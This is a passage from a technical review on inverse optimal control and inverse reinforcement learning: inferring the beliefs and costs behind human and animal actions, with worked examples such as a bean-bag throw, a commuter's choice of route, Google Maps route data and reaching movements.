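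All these estimates assume that people choose the best place to point given their costs. If they don't, as Sensinger and colleagues acknowledge, the researcher will infer a cost that the participants don't have. The assumption has some independent support from experiments in which the experimenters set the cost themselves. In one that Wolpert and Landy describe, participants reached quickly for a circle that earned points and partly overlapped another circle that lost them. Within measurement error, they aimed where the expected score was highest. But when participants had to trace a path across a surface on which some regions cost more per centimetre than others, they scored 30% less than the best path would have earned. So the assumption is safer for a single aimed movement than for a whole route.

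### A model of one throw

Körding and Wolpert knew what errors their participants faced and had to infer only the cost. In the bean-bag task, the researcher also wants to infer what the thrower expects and how well they see and throw. Straub and colleagues use a model in which all the uncertainties are proportional. A person who misjudges a 1-metre distance by 20 cm will typically misjudge a 3-metre distance by 60 cm, a pattern known as Weber's law. The scatter of the throws also grows in proportion to the distance.

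To represent this, the model uses log-normal distributions, which become ordinary bell curves when one takes logarithms. Each has a median and a width. A width of 0.2 means that values typically differ from the median by about 20%. In one of their simulations, Straub and colleagues gave the thrower these characteristics:

| Part of the model | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance the thrower expects | $\mu_0$ | 1.5 |
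| Width of the prior belief | $\sigma_0$ | 0.15 |
| Width of the visual noise | $\sigma$ | 0.2 |
| Width of the scatter in the throws | $\sigma_r$ | 0.1 |

Taking the distances to be in metres, this thrower expects about two thirds of targets to lie between 1.3 and 1.7 metres. A target appears at distance $s$, and the thrower gets an impression $m$, which has median $s$ and width $\sigma$. Combining the impression with the prior belief gives an updated belief that is also log-normal. Its width, $\sigma_{\text{post}}$, and median, $\mu_{\text{post}}$, are

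$$\sigma_{\text{post}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_{\text{post}} = \mu_0^{\,w_0}\, m^{\,w_m}$$

where the weights are $w_0 = \sigma_{\text{post}}^2/\sigma_0^2$ and $w_m = \sigma_{\text{post}}^2/\sigma^2$. They add up to one. For this thrower $\sigma_{\text{post}}^2$ is 0.0144, so the prior belief gets a weight of 0.64 and the impression 0.36. The prior counts for more because it is narrower than the visual noise.

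If the target looks 3 metres away, the median of the updated belief is $1.5^{0.64} \times 3^{0.36}$, or about 1.93 metres. This is closer to the 1.5 metres the thrower expects than to 3 metres because the thrower trusts the expectation more than the impression.

### The best aim for a squared cost

The thrower now chooses an aim, $a$, and the bag lands at $r$, which has median $a$ and width $\sigma_r$. With a squared cost, the thrower minimises the average of $(r - s)^2$ over the possible distances and landing points. The landing error does not depend on the thrower's error about the distance, so this average splits into three terms:

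$$\mathbb{E}[(r-s)^2] = \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[r] + \mathbb{E}[r^2]$$

The mean of a log-normal quantity is its median times $e^{\text{width}^2/2}$, and the mean of its square is the median squared times $e^{2\,\text{width}^2}$. Substituting these gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2a\,\mu_{\text{post}}\, e^{(\sigma_{\text{post}}^2 + \sigma_r^2)/2} + a^2 e^{2\sigma_r^2}$$

The first term does not depend on the aim. Differentiating the rest with respect to $a$ and setting the result to zero gives the best aim:

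$$a^* = \mu_{\text{post}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2 - 3\sigma_r^2}{2}\right)$$

The thrower starts from the median of the updated belief and makes two corrections. Uncertainty about the distance pushes the aim outwards, because a log-normal belief has a long tail of far distances and a squared cost penalises large misses heavily. Unsteadiness pulls the aim inwards, because longer throws scatter more. Here the corrections nearly cancel, so the best aim is 0.992 times the median. That is about 1.91 metres when the target looks 3 metres away and about 1.29 metres when it looks 1 metre away. If the thrower were three times as unsteady, the best aim for the target that looks 3 metres away would fall to 1.69 metres.

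This is the same pull towards the middle as in the earlier bell-curve example, except that the thrower now averages in proportions.

### From the throws back to the thrower

The researcher now uses the landing points to infer $\theta$, which contains the numbers in the table and any that describe the cost. This inference has its own prior, $p(\theta)$, which describes what throwers are likely to be like, whereas the thrower's prior describes where targets are likely to be. For example, Straub and colleagues start by treating all values of $\mu_0$ between 0.1 and 5 as equally likely.

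The researcher first needs the likelihood, which is the probability of a landing point given the true distance and a candidate $\theta$. Since nobody but the thrower has access to the impression $m$, the researcher averages over every impression the thrower might have had:

$$p(r \mid s, \theta) = \int p\big(r \mid a^*(m, \theta)\big)\, p(m \mid s, \theta)\, dm$$

With a squared cost, this integral simplifies to a log-normal distribution of landing points for a target at distance $s$. Its median is the best aim for a target that looks exactly $s$ away, and its squared width is $w_m^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_r^2$. For the thrower in the table, the width is about 0.12, and most of it comes from the arm because the thrower gives the noisy impression so little weight.

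Suppose a researcher is comparing two candidate throwers who are identical except that the first expects targets at 1.5 metres and the second expects them at 2 metres. A bag thrown at a target 3 metres away lands at 2.2 metres. The median landing point would be 1.91 metres for the first candidate and 2.30 metres for the second, so the throw is 1.8 times as probable under the second. The next bag is thrown at a target 1 metre away and lands at 1.25 metres. The medians are now 1.29 and 1.55 metres, so this throw is 4.3 times as probable under the first candidate. If the researcher started with no preference, the two throws together make the first candidate 2.4 times as likely as the second.

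Over many throws and all possible candidates, the same calculation becomes

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i p(r_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole set of throws. This is the researcher's posterior, an updated belief about the thrower. Because $\theta$ has several dimensions, computing the posterior at every point would take too long. Straub and colleagues instead use a sampling algorithm that moves from one candidate to another and visits each region about as often as its posterior probability warrants. It chooses its moves efficiently by calculating how the probability would change if each parameter changed slightly. The average of the visited values of $\mu_0$ then serves as an estimate of what the thrower expects, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

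Better sampling cannot remove all of that uncertainty. The weights $w_0$ and $w_m$ depend only on the ratio between the width of the prior belief and that of the visual noise, so we can learn much more from the throws about the ratio than about either width. When Straub and colleagues tested the method on simulated throwers, they fixed the visual noise at its true value. With real people, a researcher could measure the noise beforehand in a separate eyesight test.

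The model also uses $\sigma_r$ for both the actual scatter of the throws and the scatter that the thrower allows for when choosing an aim. It therefore assumes that people know how unsteady they are, which they may not. In an experiment that Wolpert and Landy describe, a drifting pattern on the screen nudged people's hands sideways as they reached, making their errors larger horizontally than vertically. The participants aimed as if their errors were the same in every direction. Their aims were close to optimal given that belief, but a model that assumed they knew the true spread of their errors would have had to explain their behaviour in some other way.

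### A network in place of the optimiser

The formula for $a^*$ exists because the cost is quadratic and the distributions are convenient. Most other costs have no such formula, so a computer has to find the best aim by trial and error. When Straub and colleagues did this to check their results, they averaged the cost over 10,000 possible target distances and 10,000 possible landing points for each aim. One such search is feasible, but the researcher needs one for every throw under every candidate $\theta$. Drawing 20,000 samples for 60 throws would take at least 1.2 million searches. The sampling algorithm also needs the rate at which each best aim changes with each parameter, which a search does not directly provide.

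This is one reason researchers so often assumed squared costs. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025) point out in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making* that a mathematically convenient assumption does not necessarily describe people correctly.

Straub and colleagues replace the search with a small neural network. Its inputs are the thrower's parameters and the impression $m$, and its output is an aim. An obvious way to train it would be to solve a large number of decision problems numerically and have the network imitate the solutions, but that would require doing the expensive searches first. Straub and colleagues train the network on the thrower's own cost instead:

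1. Pick a random thrower and a random impression, and compute the network's aim.
2. Draw 128 target distances from the thrower's updated belief, and 128 random landing errors.
3. Calculate the average cost of that aim over these possibilities.
4. Adjust the network slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and start again with new throwers.

The network doesn't need to be given the right answer, because a better aim is defined as one with a lower average cost. Step 4 requires knowing how a small change in the aim would affect the cost. The program therefore draws each landing error as a proportion before applying it to the aim. If the error is 5% too far, the bag lands at 1.05 times the aim, so any change in the aim has a definite effect on the cost.

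When the cost is squared error, the best aim is a constant multiplied by a power of $m$. Straub and colleagues built this formula into the network's last step, with an added constant to allow for other kinds of bias, and let training determine how the numbers in the formula depend on the thrower.

Training takes 500,000 steps, or about 10 minutes. Afterwards the network gives the best aim for a new thrower almost instantly, and the researcher can calculate exactly how that aim depends on every parameter. Drawing 20,000 samples for a typical set of 60 throws takes about 10 seconds. Statisticians call this amortisation, because the researcher trains the network once and reuses it in every later analysis.

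Straub and colleagues checked the network against the exact formula for squared costs, using 100 simulated throwers with 60 throws each. With either method, the inferred $\mu_0$ had a mean squared error of 0.10, or a typical error of about 0.3 for true values between 2 and 5. The network therefore added no noticeable error, and the remaining error came from having only 60 noisy throws per thrower.

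More often, researchers amortise their own inference by training a network to estimate the parameters directly from a dataset. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) does this with CogFormerV2, which covers more than 14.6 billion configurations of decision models, including choices between two options, choices among several and continuous responses. Straub and colleagues amortise only the thrower's decision and calculate the researcher's inference explicitly. This is slower once everything is trained, but the researcher can change $p(\theta)$ or the number of throws without retraining, provided that the candidates stay within the range on which the network was trained. A new family of cost functions requires a new network, and in their released code the user trains one for each cost function, specified by name.

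The method still needs a way to draw samples from the thrower's updated belief. Sampling is easy for log-normal beliefs about quantities such as distance, force or duration, but the method would not work as it stands for compass directions, where 359 degrees is next to zero. Straub and colleagues regard this as their strongest limitation.

### Seven costs and three tasks

Removing the search let Straub and colleagues compare seven cost functions on human data. In the table, $r$ is the response and $s$ is the target. The inference also estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

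| Cost function | Formula | What the person minds |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $\lvert r-s\rvert$ | The size of the error |
| Quadratic | $(r-s)^2$ | Large errors disproportionately |
| Inverted Gaussian | $1-e^{-(r-s)^2/2\gamma^2}$ | Large errors all about equally |
| Absolute with effort | $\beta\lvert r-s\rvert+(1-\beta)r^2$ | The size of the error, and effort |
| Quadratic with effort | $\beta(r-s)^2+(1-\beta)r^2$ | Large errors disproportionately, and effort |
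| Asymmetric quadratic | $2(1-\alpha)(r-s)^2$ for overshoots, $2\alpha(r-s)^2$ for undershoots | Errors in one direction more than the other |
| Linex | $\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\left(e^{\alpha(r-s)}-\alpha(r-s)-1\right)$ | Errors in one direction much more, increasingly so as they grow |

The data came from three tasks. One was the bean-bag throwing. In another, participants pressed a button to slide a simulated puck towards a target between 1 and 5 metres away, with longer presses sending it farther. In the third, participants pushed against a device to produce forces between 10 and 160 newtons. For each task, Straub and colleagues show the fits for one example participant, so the results illustrate what the method can do but don't establish what people in general believe or want.

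They ranked the cost functions by estimating how well each fitted model would predict a response left out of the fitting. All seven models assume optimal choice, so the ranking does not show whether a plain regression line would have predicted the responses just as well.

The bean-bag thrower gave the clearest result. The distance the thrower was inferred to expect was close to the true average of 2.15 metres and didn't depend much on the assumed cost. The asymmetric quadratic cost predicted the throws slightly better than the other costs did, but this is only weak evidence that the thrower minded one kind of miss more than the other.

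The participant sliding pucks tended to stop a little short of the target. The estimates of the expected distance were very uncertain, and the cost functions predicted the responses about equally well. Straub and colleagues conclude that the data from this condition are not sufficient to tell the cost functions apart. A researcher who had assumed a squared cost from the start would not have compared cost functions, and so would not have discovered this.

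Although the participant producing forces was quite accurate, the prior belief inferred for them varied greatly with the assumed cost. Perhaps this is because two influences can cancel out, as when someone who dislikes effort also expects to need large forces. The ranking of costs was more informative here than for the pucks. The absolute cost with effort explained the data best, and the Linex cost explained them worst. If we accept the best-fitting cost, this person cared about the absolute size of the error and about how hard they had to push.

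Other evidence suggests that effort matters in such tasks. Wolpert and Landy describe an experiment in which people used two fingers to produce a target total force. Pushing harder with one finger takes more effort and also makes the force more variable, but the experimenters could separate these two influences by changing the target and the pair of fingers. Both affected how people divided the force, but effort had much more weight. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, have since found that people's effort costs are complex. The squared effort term in the table may therefore need the same scrutiny that Körding and Wolpert gave to squared error.

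## Inferring beliefs and costs from behaviour that unfolds over time

Throwing a bean bag at one target does not change where the next target will be, so a researcher can treat each throw as a separate decision. In most behaviour, though, the best action depends partly on the options it leaves open. A driver who joins a motorway has to stay on it until the next exit, and someone reaching for a cup has to move in a way that lets them slow their hand down later.

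Inference therefore requires much more computation. For each candidate thrower, the researcher needed only the best aim for a given impression of the distance, but each candidate driver requires a whole plan that gives the best turn at every junction, taking into account everything that might follow. Much of the work on this problem is about making the planning fast enough to repeat thousands of times.

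### Planning a sequence of choices

Suppose a commuter can turn left out of the drive onto a motorway and reach the office in 10 minutes, or turn right and reach a fork in 4 minutes. Two back roads lead from the fork to the office, and each takes 6 minutes. All three routes therefore take 10 minutes.

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. Its states, $s$, are the situations the agent can be in, which here are home, the fork and the office. In each state the agent chooses an action, $a$. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures how good the action is in itself, and here it is minus the number of minutes the action takes. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 per year, a reward of 100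 in ten years is worth about 60 now. A 10-minute drive needs no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1 in this example.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

If an agent always chooses the best action, the value of a state is $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, which is the Bellman equation. It defines the value of each state in terms of the values of later ones, so we can solve the commuter's problem by working backwards. The fork is worth −6, so turning right is worth −4 − 6 = −10, and turning left is also worth −10.

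This model is too strict to fit to real choices. If the motorway took 9 minutes, an optimal agent would use it every morning. One recorded trip on a back road would have a probability of zero, and the researcher would have to reject that reward function however well it explained the other trips.

The usual remedy is the softmax choice rule, which gives every action some chance:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

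As before, a larger $\alpha$ means more random choices. The value of a state has to change to match, and the result is the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

The logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum, and approaches it as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. This makes a state more valuable when it has several good actions. If $\alpha$ is 1 minute, the fork is worth −5.31 instead of −6, because its two roads are equally fast. If one of the back roads took 10 minutes instead of 6, the fork would be worth −5.98, because a much worse option adds almost nothing.

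Turning right is now worth −4 − 5.31 = −9.31, compared with −10 for turning left. Under the softmax rule, the commuter turns right 67% of the time and then takes each back road equally often. The commuter therefore takes each of the three routes on a third of trips, which seems sensible when all three take the same time.

### Fitting the reward

Suppose the records show that the commuter takes the motorway on half of all mornings and each back road on a quarter. Time alone doesn't explain this, so the researcher adds a parameter, $\theta$, to the reward for taking the motorway. A positive $\theta$ means that the commuter likes motorways, and a negative one that the commuter dislikes them. The researcher then fits it in a loop:

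1. Pick a candidate value of $\theta$.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that candidate. One way is to start with a guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side of the equation to get a better guess, and repeat until the values stop changing.
3. Use the softmax rule to calculate the probability of every recorded choice, and multiply these together to get the likelihood of the data.
4. Change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 2.

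Step 4 has a simple form when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes or use of the motorway. The likelihood rises fastest when each weight changes in proportion to the amount of its feature in the data minus the amount the model predicts. With $\theta$ at zero, the model predicts the motorway on 33% of mornings, but the commuter took it on 50%, so the researcher raises $\theta$. The two figures agree when $\theta$ reaches 0.69. The commuter apparently likes the motorway enough to accept about 41 extra seconds of driving.

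(This answer is unique only because the researcher allowed a single unknown.)

Step 2 takes nearly all of the computation. When $\gamma$ is 0.95, the simple method of repeated guessing takes about 45 rounds to make the error ten times smaller. When $\gamma$ is 0.9999, as it might be for someone who makes a decision every day, it takes about 23,000. A faster method needs only a few rounds, but the number of calculations per round grows with the cube of the number of states. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and six variables with ten values each give a million states.

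Economists have found ways to avoid some of this work. Rawat and Rust describe one that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, which applies the softmax rule in reverse. If people in some state choose one action 73% of the time and another 27% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 1, then the first action must be worth 1 unit more. The researcher can therefore estimate differences in value directly from the recorded choices. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the researcher needs to solve the remaining equations only once, instead of once for every candidate. But the estimates are noisy, especially in states that few people reach. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later reduced this problem by using the fitted reward to recalculate the choice probabilities, then fitting again. If these steps are repeated until the estimates stop changing, the result is the same as solving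 the planning problem in full for every candidate.

Some newer methods use the recorded sequences of state, action and next state directly instead of estimating the transition probabilities. This helps when it is hard to say how one state leads to another. One application was to readers of serialised fiction, where the next state includes the text of the next chapter. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent knows the true probabilities.

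### Three readings of the randomness

Economists and machine learning researchers arrived at these equations independently. Economists call the method dynamic discrete choice and have used it since the 1980s. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the machine learning version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2010. Rawat and Rust show that the two methods share the soft Bellman equation and the softmax rule, and that fitting by maximum likelihood gives the same reward in both. Economists and machine learning researchers interpret the randomness in choices differently.

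The economists assume that each action has an extra reward that the agent can see and the researcher cannot. One morning the commuter may want to stop at a bakery on a back road, and another morning may hear of roadworks on the motorway. The agent picks the action with the highest total reward, so the choice only looks random to the researcher. If these hidden rewards average zero and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the softmax formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

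This also explains why the fork is worth more than −6. Someone who turns right can later pick whichever back road looks better that morning. The better of two such roads is on average 0.69 minutes better than a typical one, which raises the value of the fork to −5.31.

Ziebart and colleagues started with a question about what a researcher may conclude from limited data. Many policies match the average features of the recorded behaviour, such as the average driving time and the share of trips on the motorway. They proposed choosing the most random of these policies, because it assumes the least beyond what the data show. The measure of randomness is entropy:

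$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The policy that maximises entropy while matching the features is the softmax policy again. It is also the policy of an agent who receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its own choices. An even choice between two roads has an entropy of 0.69, so the bonus at the fork is the same 0.69 minutes that the economists attribute to the bakery and the roadworks. (The word "causal" means that only the randomness of the agent's choices counts. An earlier version also counted the randomness of the world, which made agents seem to seek risk.)

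Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a third method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in 2007. It starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the recorded behaviour, much as the researcher did for the bean-bag thrower. It also uses the softmax rule, but the values in that rule come from the ordinary Bellman equation, which takes the maximum over actions. Rawat and Rust interpret the randomness in this method as error, so that the agent sometimes chooses the wrong action but plans as if it will choose perfectly from then on.

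The commuter's fork is now worth only −6, so turning left and turning right are both worth −10, and the model predicts each on half of all mornings. The records match this prediction, so the researcher now concludes that the commuter neither likes nor dislikes motorways.

| Reading of the randomness | Inferred liking for the motorway | Predicted motorway use if one back road closes |
|---|---|---|
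| Unseen preferences | 0.69 minutes | 67% |
| Preference for randomness | 0.69 minutes | 67% |
| Error | None | 50% |

All three models fit the original records perfectly. Closing a back road would show whether the commuter plans as the error model assumes. But it could not distinguish unseen preferences from a preference for randomness, because those two models predict the same choices in every case.

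The three readings differ on what the closure would do to the commuter. The unseen-preferences and entropy readings both put the average loss at 0.29 minutes. If the commuter has unseen preferences, the loss is real, because on some mornings the closed road would have been the best one. If the 0.29 minutes is a loss of entropy, it is hard to see why anyone should mind. Under the error model nothing is lost, because an equally fast road remains. A planner weighing the closure against its benefits would have to choose between these readings without help from the recorded trips.

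The economists' reading seems the most natural for commuters, who know many things that are missing from the data, but it depends on strong assumptions. The hidden rewards must be independent from one choice to the next, which rules out a commuter who likes a particular back road every day for reasons the researcher can't see. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists make these assumptions largely because they keep the calculations manageable. Other plausible distributions, such as the normal distribution, do not give such simple formulas.

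### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application of these methods is to the routes people take in Google Maps. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred a reward function from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, each action is a turn, and the reward depends on features such as expected travel time, distance, road surface and road type.

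The best turn depends on the destination, so they inferred a reward function instead of copying drivers' turns directly. A policy would need a separate set of turns for each of the millions of possible destinations. A reward function needs only one number for each connection between roads, and a standard search algorithm can then find the best route to any destination.

The main difficulty was solving the soft Bellman equation on a network of this size. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and fitted each one separately. They also merged stretches of road with no choice of turn, and started the calculation from the value of the best single route, which is fairly close to the answer. Even so, training took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

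They also combined the different treatments of randomness in a single method, which follows the soft equations for the first $H$ turns and then assumes that the driver takes the best route for the rest of the trip. It is the maximum entropy method if $H$ is unlimited and the Bayesian one if $H$ is 1. Setting $H$ to 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than under maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may do something similar, considering many options nearby and approximating what lies beyond. This is plausible, but the gain in accuracy was tiny. For driving in nine metropolitan areas, with the most flexible reward function, the recommended route exactly matched the driver's own on 50.3% of trips with the mixture, compared with 50.1% under maximum entropy and 49.9% under the Bayesian method.

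The improvement was much larger over the existing approach, a route planner that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of car trips on which the recommended route matched the driver's exactly rose from 43% to 50%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which Barnes and colleagues could study only in the smaller set of areas, the relative improvement was 24.1%. They summarise these results as a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality.

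Most of this gain came from making the reward function more flexible. In the nine areas, the hand-tuned planner matched 42.7% of car trips, inverse reinforcement learning with a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5%, and the full model matched 50.3%. Nearly all of the full model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual connections in the road network.

These adjustments probably don't all represent preferences. The map wrongly recorded a stretch of one road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road anyway. The model fitted this behaviour by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, as if people enjoyed driving through it, when they simply knew that the road was open. Barnes and colleagues treat such cases as a useful way to find errors in the map. The reason for the high reward makes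 no difference for recommending routes, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what drivers value.

A match with the driver's route is also an imperfect measure of quality. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many of them were presumably following its suggestions. Barnes and colleagues also note that their model will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want, even though they removed poor routes from the data.

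### Tracking a belief about a belief

An arm can move in infinitely many ways, unlike a commuter choosing between a few roads. The brain adjusts the movement continuously as new information comes in, and its information about where the hand is is imperfect. Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for inferring costs from such movements.

In the model, the agent keeps a running estimate of the state, such as the position and speed of the hand. At each moment it sends the muscles a command proportional to this estimate, gets a noisy sensory observation, and updates the estimate. The cost is the squared distance from the goal plus the squared size of the commands. The noise in both commands and observations can grow with the signal, so stronger commands can produce more variable movements.

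A researcher can film the hand, but the observations, the estimate and the commands are all hidden. This creates a problem that the commuter example didn't have. The researcher could treat the commuter's location as all that mattered for the next choice. The hand's present position is not enough to predict its next one, because the movement depends on where the agent thinks the hand is. Earlier positions contain clues about that, so the probability of a recorded movement depends on its whole history:

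$$p(x_{1:T} \mid \theta) = p(x_1 \mid \theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $\theta$ contains the costs the researcher wants to infer. Schultheis and colleagues summarise the history in a belief about the agent's estimate and update that belief at every step, so they don't have to go back over the whole history.

To see how this works, consider an invented agent whose hand is 10 cm from a target. At each step the agent tries to cover half of the distance that it believes remains. Its movements have random errors of about 20% of their intended length. The researcher thinks the agent's estimate of the distance is probably around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. One step of the calculation then goes as follows:

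1. **Predict the next position.** The agent will probably move about 5 cm and leave 5 cm to go. The prediction is uncertain because the agent may have misjudged the distance and because its movement may go wrong. Together, these give a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm.
2. **Compare it with the recording.** The hand actually moves 6 cm and stops 4 cm from the target. The researcher records the probability of this under the prediction.
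3. **Revise the belief about what the agent thought.** The hand went 1 cm farther than expected. Misjudgement and unsteadiness contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so the researcher attributes about half of the extra movement to each. The agent probably meant to move 5.5 cm, and so probably thought the target was 11 cm away.
4. **Work out what the agent believes now.** After an intended movement of 5.5 cm, the agent would expect 5.5 cm to remain. Its senses also gave it a noisy reading of the original distance, which was really 10 cm. If it corrects its estimate by a fifth of the difference, it now believes that about 5.3 cm remain.

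The researcher therefore expects the next movement to be about 2.6 cm. Someone who assumed the agent knew its true position would expect 2 cm.

To infer the costs, the researcher repeats the calculation with different candidate costs. An agent who minds effort more might try to cover only 40% of the remaining distance at each step. That agent should be 6 cm from the target after the first step, so the recorded 4 cm is about a third as probable as before. Over many steps and movements, these differences in probability show which costs fit best.

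In the real method, the researcher has to calculate figures like the 40% rather than choose them. For each candidate set of costs, a separate calculation works out how strongly the agent should respond to its estimate and how much it should trust its senses. One can solve these two problems independently in simpler models, but not with signal-dependent noise, because a stronger command also makes the hand's position harder to predict. Schultheis and colleagues use an existing method that alternates between the two, holding one fixed while it improves the other. This takes about a second for a reaching movement, which is manageable with three unknown costs but would become slow with many more.

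When the size of the noise depends on a command that the researcher is uncertain about, the distribution of possible next positions is no longer exactly a bell curve. Schultheis and colleagues approximate it with the bell curve that has the same average and spread, which keeps every step of the calculation short.

They tested the method on simulated reaching movements with known costs for effort and for speed and acceleration at the end of the movement. They measured error on a logarithmic scale, so the error depended on the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

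| What the inference assumes about noise | Error in the inferred costs |
|---|---|
| Noise grows with the signal | 0.027 |
| Noise is constant, at the average level in the simulated movements | 0.702 |
| Signal-dependent noise does not exist | 1.766 |

In natural logarithms, an error of 0.027 means estimates were typically within about 3% of the true value. An error of 0.702 means they were wrong by a factor of two, and 1.766 by a factor of nearly six. The version with average noise also had an unfair advantage, because a researcher would not normally know the average level without knowing the true costs.

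The large errors make sense because when strong commands are unreliable, even someone who doesn't mind effort has a reason to move gently. A model that leaves out this kind of noise can account for the gentle movement only by adjusting the costs. All of these tests used movements generated by the same model that the inference assumes, so they show that the method works when the model is correct but don't show whether the model describes people accurately.

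Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey that reached from a central point to surrounding targets and held its hand there for a reward. The recordings contained only positions, so the method had to infer the hand's speed and acceleration as well as the monkey's beliefs. Movements simulated with the inferred costs closely resembled the real ones. This is encouraging, but researchers had much the same evidence when they assumed a cost and compared simulated movements with recorded ones. Nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the similarity can't show that the inferred ones are correct. A later study of people tracking a moving target had an independent measurement to check against.

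### Agents with a mistaken model of the world

The reaching study inferred only the agent's costs and assumed that the agent understood its own arm correctly. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They suppose that an animal may have a wrong internal model but still choose the best actions according to it, which they call "rational but not optimal". The researcher knows how the world really works, and infers both the rewards the animal seeks and its internal model of the world.

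Their example is a task that neuroscientists use with animals in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes on the ground and disappears, and the animal has to steer to where it was. There are no landmarks, so the animal must use the way the ground seems to flow past to work out how far it has travelled. It gets a reward if it stops close enough. An animal that overestimates its speed would tend to stop too early, even if it wanted the reward very much.

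Planning in this task is hard, and the researcher would have to repeat it for every combination of rewards and beliefs. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by training one pair of neural networks in advance to choose good actions for the whole range of possible agents, the same shortcut as in the bean-bag study. To fit an agent, the method alternates between filling in plausible versions of what the agent saw and adjusting the agent's parameters to make its recorded actions more probable.

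Kwon and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent, and the inferred parameters closely matched the true ones after 500 fireflies. Animals do the task hundreds of times, so this is a realistic amount of data. But the simulated agent was designed to plan optimally given its own beliefs and costs, and a real animal might not. The method also requires a record of the agent's actions, which is easy to get when an animal steers through a virtual world but not when the actions are commands to its muscles.

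*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the belief-tracking method to cases where the actions are hidden and the movements follow non-linear equations. For example, the position of the hand depends non-linearly on the angles of the shoulder and elbow. The method treats such relationships as linear near the recorded movement. Because it starts from the recording, it doesn't have to search repeatedly for the best path.

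They tested it on a problem in which an agent has to reach a target in a dark part of a room. The agent sees its own position more accurately near a light, which is in the other direction. The best plan is to go towards the light first, so that the agent can find out where it is, and then head for the target. Someone watching might mistake this for a preference for the light.

Straub and colleagues simulated 100 such journeys by an agent that saw poorly in the dark and had no preference for light. They then inferred the target, how well the agent could see and how much it preferred light. Their estimates were close to the true values, so the method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision. For comparison, they used a maximum causal entropy method that did not model what the agent could see. It found the target, but attributed the detour to a preference for the bright side of the room.

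This success depended on what the researchers had specified in advance. Their model included the location of the light and a formula for how vision worsens with distance from it, so they had to infer only the strength of that effect. With the wrong formula, a liking for the light might again have explained the behaviour better. The model also assumes that the agent's belief about its position is roughly a bell curve, and would probably fail for an agent who thought it might be in either of two quite different places.

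## Telling beliefs and costs apart

A researcher can confuse beliefs with costs in a single bean bag throw as easily as in a dark room, even if they are right that the thrower picks the best aim. In an earlier example, a researcher who ignored effort inferred that the thrower had a mistaken belief about the targets, and this wrong model fitted the aims closely. In the log-normal model of throwing, a wrong model of this kind can fit perfectly.

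### Two throwers with identical throws

Suppose the thrower minimises the average of $(r-s)^2 + k r^2$, where $k$ is how much they mind effort compared with missing. The extra term multiplies the $a^2$ part of the expected cost by $1+k$, so the best aim is the earlier one divided by $1+k$. In logarithms, this is

$$\log a^* = w \log m + (1-w)\log \mu_0 - \log(1+k) + c$$

Here $w$ is the weight the thrower gives to the visual impression $m$, and $\mu_0$ is the median distance they expect. The constant $c$ depends only on the widths of the prior belief, the visual noise and the scatter of the throws. We can treat these widths as known for now.

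The expected distance and the cost of effort only raise or lower the whole line, so one can compensate for the other. If the prior belief and the visual noise both have a width of 0.2, then $w$ is one half. A thrower who expects targets at 1.5 metres and has $k = 0.2$ then behaves exactly like one who expects them at 1.042 metres (1.5 divided by 1.2 squared) and doesn't mind effort. Their throws also scatter by the same amount, so each landing point has the same probability for both, and we could not tell them apart even from a million throws.

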